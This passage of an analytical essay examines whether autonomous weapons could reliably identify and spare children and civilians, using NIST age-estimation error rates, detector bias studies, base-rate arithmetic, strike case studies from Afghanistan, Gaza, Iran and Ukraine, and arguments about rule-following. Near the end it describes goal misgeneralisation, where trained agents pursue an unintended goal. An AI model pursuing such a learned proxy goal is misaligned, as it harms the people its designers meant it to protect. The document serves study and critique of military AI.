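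A designer cannot tell from an average error how often the software mistakes a child for an adult. NIST measures something close to this because many shops and websites use a policy called Challenge 25. The legal limit is 18, but anyone the software estimates to be under 25 has to show proof of age. The seven-year gap allows for errors. For three of the 33 algorithms in NIST's August 2025 results, the table shows the share of people at each true age whom the algorithm estimated to be at least 25. The photographs are of good quality and were taken in immigration offices.

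| True age | One of the best (Regula) | An older entry (ROC, 2023) | The weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 24.6% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 10.3% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 13.8% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 29.5% | 71.7% |

With the threshold set at 25, seven years above the age of adulthood, one of the best algorithms still estimated about one 17-year-old in forty to be over it. A weapon that used this algorithm and spared everyone estimated to be under 25 would also spare about 88 per cent of 20-year-old enemy soldiers, and armies have many soldiers of that age. Raising the threshold to 28 would cut the error for 17-year-olds to 0.5 per cent, but the weapon would then spare 97 per cent of the 20-year-olds. A shop can ask for a passport when it is unsure of a customer's age, but a weapon has no such second check.

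Later results have not removed the problem. In May 2026 the lowest Challenge 25 error rate was 1.7 per cent, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Singal (2026) notes in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the ranking of the algorithms changes with the threshold, the image resolution and the people pictured. An army therefore could not simply buy the top-ranked product.

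Age is much easier to estimate in small children. On visa photographs from Mexico, the most accurate algorithm was wrong by about four months on average for babies under one, compared with three and a half years for people of 30. A clear portrait of a girl of five or six would therefore leave little doubt that she was a child. Teenagers are harder to classify, and they are also far more likely to be carrying a rifle. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, reports that the British regulator Ofcom thinks current methods separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old, who fall on either side of the treaty age of 15.

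The error rates also vary with where people come from. In the August 2025 results for 17-year-old men, most of the algorithms made their worst mistakes on those from West Africa, a group in which NIST includes people born in Sierra Leone and Liberia. One algorithm estimated that 6 per cent of the East Europeans were 25 or over, compared with 84 per cent of the West Africans. Better algorithms had much smaller gaps. Regula's figure was zero for East European men and 3 per cent for West African men, but 7 per cent for East African women of the same age. A designer who tested such software only on Europeans would badly underestimate how often it would fail in the wars where British soldiers and others have met armed children.

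Even one person's estimated age is unstable. NIST ran the algorithms on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken almost every day since 2000, holding the camera the same way each time. His estimated age jumped from one day to the next, and nearly every algorithm's estimates varied with a standard deviation of two years or more. Aging can't explain these daily changes, so the cause must have been something like his hair or the lighting.

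### Finding the child at all

Before software can estimate someone's age, it has to detect that a person is there. Researchers on driverless cars have tested how well software does this. In 2019 *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* compared many detection methods and found that the 24 best all missed children more often than adults. It suggested several reasons. Children are smaller, and detectors do poorly on small figures. Children also run, play and bend down to pick things up. They appear less often in street photographs, partly because they are at school when people take the pictures, so the software has fewer examples to learn from.

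*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with eight newer detectors and more than 8,000 street pictures. On average, the proportion of children the detectors missed was 20.14 per cent higher than the proportion of adults. The difference between men and women was about 1 per cent overall, although the detectors missed women more often at night. These detectors are several years old, and a military system might well do better, particularly if its builders deliberately collected pictures of children.

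The study also shows how the grounding problem gets into the training data. Nobody knew the pedestrians' ages, so two people looked at each picture and labelled everyone "child" or "adult" by appearance, using only figures at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. The labellers usually agreed, but only about who looked like a child. Software trained on such labels, even if it matched them perfectly, would class a tall 15-year-old as an adult whenever the labellers would have. It would also have no examples of the small or half-hidden figures that the labellers could not judge confidently. At 4 centimetres to a pixel, the six-year-old girl would be 29 pixels tall, well below the 50-pixel minimum.

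A weapon that failed to detect a child would omit her from its estimate of how many bystanders an attack would kill, and it might bomb the house she was in even though it would not aim at her. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe this kind of failure as one of two ways biased data can harm civilians. Their example is a system trained on data that includes few wheelchair users, which may fail to detect people in wheelchairs near a target.

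A system can also mistake civilians for threats. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, imagine one trained to classify groups of armed men as targets. In some places men carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate, and the system would include them. The danger is greatest where fighters do not wear uniforms, because designers then have to rely on assumptions about how an enemy behaves.

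More representative data would reduce both errors, but Bruun and Bo point out a drawback to collecting it. To teach a system how people in a particular valley dress, travel and hold weddings, an army would have to watch them closely, and they might reasonably object.

### Why 95 per cent accuracy can mean mostly wrong

Suppose engineers solve most of these problems and build a very good detector of armed people. In this invented example, a town has 10,000 inhabitants, 100 of them armed. The detector correctly identifies 95 per cent of the armed people and 95 per cent of the unarmed people.

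- Of the 100 armed people, it flags 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,900 unarmed people, it wrongly flags 5 per cent, or 495.
- It therefore flags 590 people, of whom 95 are armed.

Only 16 per cent of the flagged people are armed, though a commander who had heard that the detector was "95 per cent accurate" might expect 95 per cent of them to be. This happens without any malfunction, because unarmed people are so much more common in the town that a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the armed people do.

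The share of flags that are right depends on where the army uses the detector. Along a trench line with 1,000 people, 900 of them armed, the same detector would flag 855 armed people and 5 unarmed ones, so more than 99 per cent of the flags would be right. A commander can therefore learn very little about how accurate the flags would be in a market square from a test in a military exercise full of soldiers.

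The same error rates are less alarming when the label protects people. If 100 of 10,000 enemy fighters were children and an equally accurate detector looked for children, it would flag 590 fighters, and the weapon would not attack any of them. Those 590 would include 495 adults whom an army would want to attack, and the detector would miss 5 children, who could still be attacked. This supports Galliott and Scholz's idea of using an imperfect detector only to stop attacks.

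### What better sensing could do

Optimists can accept all these figures and still reply that engineers will improve on them. Cameras get sharper, and a drone can fly closer than a soldier would dare to go. A weapon can also combine different kinds of sensor. The German artillery shell SMArt 155, which *A next generation protective emblem* describes, uses infrared and radar to look for targets within about 150 metres. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks without human confirmation if two of the three match. A wooden model of a tank might have the right shape, but it would have the wrong material and, unless someone heated it, the wrong temperature.

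Longer observation should help too. Suppose the detector in the town takes a second look at everyone it flagged, and its mistakes this time are independent of its first ones. It would flag about 90 of the 95 armed people again, but only about 25 of the 495 unarmed ones. The share of flagged people who were really armed would rise from 16 to 78 per cent. A third look would raise it to almost 99 per cent, but by then the detector would have missed about 14 of the original 100 armed people.

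Arkin adds that a robot doesn't need to protect its own life. A frightened soldier who thinks he sees a gun may fire because waiting could get him killed, but a robot can wait because only equipment is at risk. This is the best part of the optimist's case, and waiting would have given Tamir Rice a chance to survive.

The calculation for repeated looks assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, which often would not be true. If a man's shovel looks like a rifle because of its length and the way he carries it, it will probably still look like a rifle in the next hundred frames. Watching longer helps when something changes, such as when he starts to dig. But a weapon guarding a convoy cannot spend ten minutes observing a man with a launcher on his shoulder, because he could kill the people in the lorries in that time. Armies also want these systems partly for their speed, as Bruun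 and Bo observe, so a commander may not let one wait.

### What better sensing could not do

Some of these errors are plainly failures of measurement. A sharp enough picture will distinguish a shovel from a rifle, a toy gun with a visible plastic seam from a real one, and, even in bad light, a tripod from a weapon. It will also show a child whom the software missed because she was small. Engineers can reduce such errors with better cameras and data, and can check their progress by comparing the system's output with what was actually there.

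Better pictures and fairer training data would make age estimates more accurate, especially for people whose ages today's software estimates poorly. But two people born on the same day can look several years apart, and no camera can remove that difference. Some doubt will remain near a legal limit of 15 or 18, and somebody has to decide whether to treat a person in that range as a child or an adult.

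The sensors may have identified the herder's rifle correctly. Suppose 40 of the 100 armed people in the invented town are herders, hunters and shop guards. A perfect detector would flag all 100 armed people and nobody else, and if the weapon treated "armed" as "enemy", 40 of them would be the wrong people to attack. Combining sensors would not help, because the rifle's shape, material and temperature would only confirm that it is a rifle. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, makes the general point that a person's legal status changes with context and conduct, whereas a target profile is a simplified representation of a person.

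Longer observation could still help identify the herder. A man who spends the morning walking behind sheep is probably a herder, and a system could learn that pattern. But a fighter may own sheep, and a herder may pick up his rifle because he has heard a drone. To interpret what he does next, the system would need information about how people in that valley act when they are frightened. Its designers would also need to have decided how much evidence is enough to justify killing him.

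## What happened when children and weapons were judged from sensor data?

Armed forces have already killed people based on judgements like these. In the best-documented cases, people interpreted the images and decided to fire, so these cases are only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. They do show that labels such as "child" or "rifle" came much more from the people watching than from the camera. Software reportedly helped choose targets in Gaza and in the US campaign against Iran, and drones in Ukraine have killed people whom no human had selected.

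### Uruzgan, 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team landed near a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that fighters were gathering to attack the team. A few miles to the north, three vehicles were driving towards the village, and the crew of a Predator drone watched them for more than three hours. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, calls the transcript of the crew's conversation the only public record of a military drone crew at work during a live operation.

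The people in the vehicles were shopkeepers, students, patients on their way to a doctor and families visiting relatives. According to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, they included several women and as many as four children under six. They were travelling together and in the dark because they feared the Taliban.

The drone's crew in Nevada and image analysts in Florida watched the same video, and the analysts typed what they saw into a chat window. The crew radioed some of this to an air controller on the ground in Afghanistan, who could not see the video, and the controller told the captain in command. The captain could order a strike if he was reasonably certain that the vehicles were a legitimate target and posed an imminent threat, although under US rules "imminent" did not have to mean immediate. In practice, the crew and the controller looked for weapons, "military-age males"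 and movements that suggested an attack. The controller had called the vehicles "bad" before the Predator arrived, and had said that they would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack.

The evidence for weapons was poor. When the pilot thought he saw a rifle, the camera operator suggested it might just be a warm spot in the infrared image. When cold spots appeared on the passengers' chests, the pilot said that Afghans had taken to hiding weapons under their clothes, so not seeing a rifle was treated as a sign that someone was hiding one. By the end the crew had counted three rifles and the analysts had agreed, but nobody found any weapons after the strike.

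At 5.37 a.m. the analysts reported at least one child next to one of the vehicles. The camera operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot asked why the analysts had not said "possible child", and why they were so quick to call children but not a rifle. He then reported a possible rifle and two "possible children" to the controller. The analysts' messages had not included the word "possible", at least as an officer later read them out to investigators, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. A few minutes later the analysts reported a man helping a child into a vehicle. At about the same time the crew thought they saw a scuffle, and the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields".

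Two hours later the pilot passed on a new count of 21 military-age males, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed they were about twelve, the pilot radioed that they were probably in their early teens, and the analysts agreed that they were adolescents and soon reduced the number to one. The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder points out that only the description of the scene had changed during this two-minute exchange.

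The terms used for age were also imprecise. The controller told investigators that an adolescent was someone of 15, "a young adult", and that a military-age male could be as young as 13. The captain said some Afghans who fought alongside his team were 12. But being old enough to fire a rifle does not make anyone, child or adult, a fighter. Even under the conduct rule, which ignores age, soldiers would have needed evidence of what these people were doing or of their role in an armed group.

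The vehicles had meanwhile turned west, away from the team. The crew thought the drivers might be circling to attack from another side. The analysts wrote that the vehicles were too far away for that, but the crew never told the controller this. Investigators later asked the controller whether the travellers could have done anything to prevent the attack, and he replied that they could have driven north.

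A military lawyer in Kandahar, Captain Brad Cowan, drew different conclusions from the same video. He reasoned that with such a poor picture, anyone the analysts could recognise as a child must be fairly young. He saw no sign of hostile intent, and he thought a few rifles meant little in a country where everybody had one. He advised against an air strike, and his commander decided to have helicopters stop the vehicles so that soldiers could search them. The captain on the ground did not know about this plan. He believed the convoy was about to finish surrounding his team, and he ordered two other helicopters to attack. Their crews had heard of 21 military-age males and at least three weapons, but nobody had mentioned adolescents, let alone children, according to an account quoted by Dead Wild Roses (2015).

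The helicopters destroyed all three vehicles, which were by then between 15 and 21 kilometres from the team. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, and village elders counted 23, including boys aged three and four. When the Predator crew saw people in bright clothing waving at the helicopters, they realised that the survivors were women and children. The camera operator said, "Younger than an adolescent to me."

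US investigators concluded that the drone crew had ignored or played down any information that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that command posts had failed to analyse the situation properly. Four officers were reprimanded and two junior officers received milder admonishments, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The investigators found no breach of the law of war, but they recommended that the military stop using the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility.

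The investigators thought that the analysts' assessments could have prevented the strike if the crew had passed on the word "children". Holder largely accepts this but adds that the controller did hear about possible children, and responded by asking whether they were old enough to fight. The timing supports Holder's point, because the controller first heard about them more than three hours before the attack, and no rule required anyone to stop on hearing it. Holder thinks that the crew did not lie but were already convinced that they were watching the Taliban, so they treated each requirement for a strike as a hurdle to clear and did not ask who the passengers were. Beier, a political scientist, argues that the drone's-eye view in effect turned the children into child soldiers, although none of them belonged to an armed group.

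This error was entirely human. A classifier would have had to work with the same warm and cold spots, but a desire for a strike or arguments with the analysts would not have affected its output. Its designer could still have built in the same mistake, for example by setting the minimum age for a possible fighter at 13.

### Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander responsible, later gave an hour-by-hour account of the strike at a press briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021).

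More than 60 intelligence reports had warned of further attacks by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a common car in Kabul. At 8.52 a.m. on 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound the military had linked to ISIS-K, and someone there handed over a bag. As many as six drones had been watching the compound, and the military followed the car for the next eight hours.

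The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. He picked up passengers, drove to the organisation's office and unloaded bags and jugs. In the afternoon several men loaded the boot with items that the strike team took for explosives, but Ahmadi had been collecting water. Airwars (2023), which tracks civilian deaths, found in the investigation file that an official had said the "careful" and "gingerly" way Ahmadi loaded the car counted towards the decision to strike. People also tend to handle full containers of water carefully.

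Shortly before five o'clock, the car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport. A man walked up to it, and the team took him for an accomplice. They fired a single missile, set to explode inside the car to spare bystanders. It produced a much larger fireball than they expected, which seemed to confirm that the car had contained explosives. Investigators later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball.

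The strike killed three men and seven children. The team had reported only two adult men. A later review of the video found partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard. The Air Force inspector general, quoted in KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, said a child was apparent about two minutes before the launch, although not visible to the team at the time. Trees and an overhanging roof had blocked part of the view.

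The team made two different mistakes that day. They did not see the children, which a lower drone or a better angle might have prevented. The cameras recorded the jugs, but the team misjudged what was in them and why someone was loading them into a car. Sharper pictures would not necessarily have corrected that mistake.

Longer observation did not correct the mistake either, because the first suspicion affected how the team interpreted everything that followed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, yet he also said there had been no time to establish a "pattern of life", meaning the normal routine of the people being watched. That was probably the information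 the team needed most. Reporters later found that Ahmadi's movements had been typical of his working day, but eight hours of video from a single day could not show that.

No autonomous weapon was involved, and people drew every inference about Ahmadi's car. But the car would also have matched an autonomous weapon's target profile of "white Corolla that has visited the compound and carries heavy containers."

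Airwars found similar errors in other declassified US files. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, people watching a video feed thought someone was dragging "an unknown heavy object". After an allegation of civilian harm, reviewers watched the recording on a larger, 62-inch screen and saw that the object was a person "of possible smaller stature". It was a child, whom the strike had killed. In Raqqa, Syria, in 2016, US-led forces watched a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians in the strike. In 2017 they attacked a vehicle because it was travelling fast, and reviewers soon recognised the two dead as children.

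### Lavender in Gaza

In Uruzgan and Kabul, people decided whom to watch, but a decision-support system can make that first selection by searching data about a whole population for people who resemble known fighters.

The journalist Yuval Abraham described such a system, called Lavender, in +972 Magazine in April 2024, relying on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. According to Abraham, Lavender drew on mass surveillance of Gaza's residents and gave almost all of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The evidence could include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses. Officers could lower the score threshold when they wanted more targets, and at one point the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

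Abraham reports that the army approved wide use of these lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. If that figure held for the whole list, the system had wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000. The share of mistakes would also have changed whenever officers moved the threshold. Those at risk included police officers, civil defence workers, people with the same name as a militant, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. One officer objected that the training examples of "Hamas operatives" had included civil defence workers. If so, the system had learned a broader category than the law allows soldiers to attack.

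The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, and that before bombing a junior operative's home they had to check only that the target was male. That check would not exclude a teenage boy. Other children were at risk even if nobody mistook them for targets, because the army often attacked these men at home. The officers said that in the early weeks it was permissible to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative.

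The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether officers used a score to prompt an investigation or to replace one, which matters even if the software is the same.

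The officers' account fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it properly. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns that this is particularly likely when time is short, and that a system looking for links to fighters might pick out someone who merely went to the same school as one. Article 36, in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, calls on states to stop using such systems to recommend targets until there are rules for them. It argues that the pattern so far has been more attacks with very little human evaluation.

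Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. If Abraham's sources are right, it proposed the wrong people and officers approved them. But a reviewer who checks only whether the target is male would correct very few of the mistakes that an autonomous weapon using the same scores would make.

### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that about 120 children died. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

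The best-supported explanation is an out-of-date record. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, which the US was attacking. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. The label "military" was correct when it was first applied, but nobody changed it when the building became a school.

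Officers may have had a chance to find the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If that is true, it was the opposite of automation bias, since people disregarded the software's warnings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law requires.

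AI's part in the strike is less clear. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Newsweek reports that Maven, which Palantir supplies, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame both over-reliance on AI and old intelligence for the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

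Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told reporters that the delay since then was due to further examination of failures going back years. In July the Associated Press (2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November.

An outdated record can lead to a missile strike on a school without any AI, and a failure of human record-keeping has been confirmed at Minab. A failure of decision support is so far only suspected. Software that produces targets faster than people can check them makes an outdated record more likely to go unnoticed, but this would make AI a contributing cause at Minab only if the pace prevented a check there, and the published evidence does not establish that.

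People had fixed the coordinates before the launch, so the error was not an autonomous one, but an autonomous weapon could fail in the same way if it relied on a stored map to identify military buildings. The safeguard that Galliott and Scholz propose would have helped only if the missile could recognise a school, and schools have no emblem under the law of war like the red cross on a hospital roof.

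### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

The first people killed by fully autonomous drones were probably Russian soldiers. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in a Ukrainian test in 2024 and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that after a launch "we know everything will be dead" inside the area the operators have chosen.

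Nobody has reported that the drones hit the wrong people, but his description suggests that choosing the area was the main way of distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Nearly everyone in a field at the front may be a soldier, so the test provides little evidence of how the drones would perform in a village. It also does not show that they could have recognised a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender.

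In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone steered itself using a commercially available Nvidia chip and had no link to a human operator. It failed to fly over a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

This is the clearest autonomous error of these cases, but on this account the error was in how the weapon flew. The software did not mistake the civilians for propane tanks, and it may never have detected them. Russian operators had already decided to attack a petrol station, an attack that was lawful only if the station was a military objective. A pilot with a working video link might have steered over the building or called off the attack, although piloted drones and ordinary missiles also go astray.

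Castellanos-Jankiewicz, who is arguing for a treaty, adds that when jamming cuts a drone's radio link, nobody can check what it detected or why it attacked, even afterwards. In Zaporizhzhia, forensic analysts could at least establish how the drone had steered. In Uruzgan, investigators could trace the word "children" from a chat window in Florida to a radio in Afghanistan and ask each person who used it what they had meant.

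## Can a system learn a moral concept nobody stated?

Investigators could ask the people involved in the Uruzgan strike what they meant by "child", but nobody can question an image classifier this way. Engineers might train a weapon on thousands of decisions by conscientious soldiers, hoping it will also learn the soldiers' unwritten norms. Even if the weapon spares every child in its tests, the engineers will not know whether it spared them because they were children.

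Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, doubts that a system trained only on lawful actions, with no explicit representation of the law, would learn that deliberately attacking civilians is always illegal. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Schieman thinks the system would pick up patterns, much as a chatbot picks up language, and would at best learn something close to that rule, such as that soldiers do not attack civilians if other things are equal. The two rules may give the same answer in every case the engineers test, but the second has exceptions, and nobody can tell from the network's weights what they are.

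Schieman gives an example of how a system could learn a rule without learning its purpose. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In wars against insurgents, the rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving life-saving care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons. A system trained on those decisions would learn that the emblem determines whether a vehicle may be attacked, but it would have little evidence that the emblem is meant to protect the wounded.

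### Matching a rule and following it

Schieman relies on the philosopher Paul Boghossian's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in line with it. If you answer an email the moment it arrives, you may be following a rule of answering all email immediately, or you may just have had a free minute. According to Boghossian's *Epistemic Rules* (2008), a person who follows a rule has in some sense accepted it, and acts correctly or incorrectly by its standard. The acceptance must also explain what the person does and supply the person's reason for doing it.

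Acting in line with a rule is not enough to count as following it, because anything you do is in line with infinitely many rules. Schieman sits at his computer in shoes, with music on, but is not following a rule that requires shoes or music. Following a rule also doesn't require acting in line with it, which Schieman overlooks in his summary of the theory. If a soldier is committed to sparing children but kills a boy he mistook for a man in the dark, he is still following the norm.

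Boghossian also allows a weaker sense in which a calculator follows the rule for addition. The rule it has internalised explains its answers, although a calculator has no reasons for anything. This is probably the sense that matters to an engineer. An internal representation of childhood has to change what the weapon does, but the weapon need not care about children.

Schieman finds it hard to see how a system could extend the law to new cases without explicitly representing it. Boghossian's own argument counts against this. To apply a stated rule, you have to infer what it requires in the case in front of you, and inference itself follows rules. If those rules also had to be stated, and then applied by a further inference, you could never begin. Some rule-following must therefore be "blind", so a network that contains no written rule may still follow one. But Boghossian also denies that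 merely tending to behave in the right way amounts to following a rule, and he regards the problem as unsolved.

### A thousand decisions

Imagine that engineers train a weapon on 1,000 decisions by soldiers whose judgement they trust.

| Person in the picture | Number of decisions | What the soldiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Armed adult | 300 | Attacked |
| Unarmed adult | 550 | Spared |
| Unarmed child | 150 | Spared |
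| Armed child | 0 | – |

The rule "spare the unarmed and attack everyone else" fits all 1,000 decisions, and so does "spare the unarmed, spare children, and attack everyone else". The two rules differ only on how to treat an armed child, and these soldiers never met one.

A very simple model makes the gap visible. It receives two facts about each person, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and attacks if the score is above zero:

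score = −1 + 2 × armed + *c* × child

An armed adult scores 1 and an unarmed adult −1, so the model gets both right. An unarmed child scores −1 + *c*, which is below zero for any *c* less than 1. If training produces a *c* of 0, an armed child scores 1 and the model attacks, whereas with a *c* of −2 an armed child scores −1 and the model holds fire. *c* could also be 0.5, so that being a child counts slightly in favour of an attack, and the model would still spare all 150 children in the data. The value of *c* depends on details such as the starting weights and how long the training runs.

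The engineers would normally hold back some decisions to test the model. If those come from the same soldiers in the same places, they contain no armed children either, so all three versions get a perfect score. Another 100,000 decisions of the same kind would not help tell the versions apart.

Twenty pictures of armed children would help if the people labelling them agreed. If everyone wrote "spare", the first rule would make 20 mistakes and the second none. If they wrote "spare" on ten and "attack" on ten, with no pattern to the split, each rule would make ten mistakes and the pictures wouldn't help the engineers choose between them. Lawyers already disagree about such cases. A labeller who applied the conduct rule would allow more attacks than one who shared Provost's presumption. Some of the disagreement might follow a pattern that a system could learn, for instance if everyone wrote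 "spare" for a six-year-old with a pistol and "attack" for a 17-year-old boy firing at a clinic. The rest is disagreement about what is right, and a majority vote among labellers hides it.

People are not even consistent with themselves. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites studies in which judgements of what is rational varied between individuals, and people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Those studies were not about killing, but there is no obvious reason to expect people labelling combat pictures to be more consistent.

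An unwritten norm may also leave no trace in the records, because the stronger the norm, the less likely anyone is to record the alternative. Nobody on the Afghan mountainside suggested shooting the girl with the goats, so a log of the team's decisions would probably not mention shooting her as an option.

### Older puzzles, newer results

Saul Kripke published the philosophical version of this problem in 1982, as a reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that the answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All your past sums used numbers below 57, so they fit both addition and quus.

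The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic is asking what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus, not questioning your memory or your arithmetic. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no such fact exists, but other people can properly say you mean plus if your answers agree with theirs often enough. An engineer can set the metaphysics aside but still has a practical problem, because the soldiers' 1,000 decisions don't include the case where the two rules give different answers.

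Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models. In one test they gave models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every step. With five-digit numbers, the model Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but it had followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35 digits it got 39 right. These were fairly small open models, so we can infer little from the figures about how well the strongest systems of 2026 do arithmetic. But the results show that a right answer can be weak evidence about how a system reached it, even when the system has been given the rule.

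Computer scientists call a related problem shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where they were instead of what they looked like. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that it should use shape rather than position. A different type of network, designed to respond to a shape in the same way wherever it appears, could not have taken this shortcut, because its designer would have supplied the assumption missing from the data, that position doesn't matter.

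Geirhos and colleagues warned that much bigger datasets would still contain shortcuts, and later work mostly bears them out:

- *MVI-Bench* (2025) concludes that shortcuts are still hard to prevent when training supplies the right answers without the reasons for them. A log of past strikes is data of just this kind.
- *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that guiding image models with language made them rely less on misleading cues, such as the background behind a bird.
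- *SPELUNKA* (2026) reports that models combining images and text still pick up accidental associations, and that these are hard to find without knowing beforehand what to look for.

A system that acts can learn the wrong goal in the same way. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe systems that competently pursue an unwanted goal even though their designers specified the right one. In the standard example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that the agent learned to go to the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the end, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

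More recent work suggests that the outcome is less arbitrary than it sounds. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object such as a red cross in a maze, then put each agent in mazes with two objects it had not been trained to choose between. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects the agents chose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents that had learned one goal and then a second still tended to choose objects with features of the first.

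These were toy mazes with twelve training objects, but the finding is relevant to weapons. Engineers might first train a network to find rifles and later train it to spare children. If the same holds for such a network, the first training could still influence it in cases the second did not cover, and reversing the order might produce a weapon that behaves differently.

### When the soldiers themselves were wrong

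Real records, unlike the examples so far, contain soldiers' mistakes. The records of the Uruzgan strike include a decision to attack a convoy with small children in it, and a system that copied its training data would learn from that decision too. To discount it, the system would have to take into account what the people involved were trying to do.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2017 that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goal. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns the goal into actions and includes all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the actions, and for any goal there is some planner that would produce exactly those actions. For example, the soldiers who spared the girl may have wanted her to live and acted sensibly, or they may have wanted her dead and always done the opposite of what they wanted. The second explanation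 reverses both the goal and the planner, so it predicts the same actions as the first.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and showed that the reversed version is about as simple as the sensible one. An explanation in which the soldiers want nothing, and just happen to behave as they do, is close to the simplest possible. The sensible explanation is probably more complex than that, because it has to include a lot of detail about human error.

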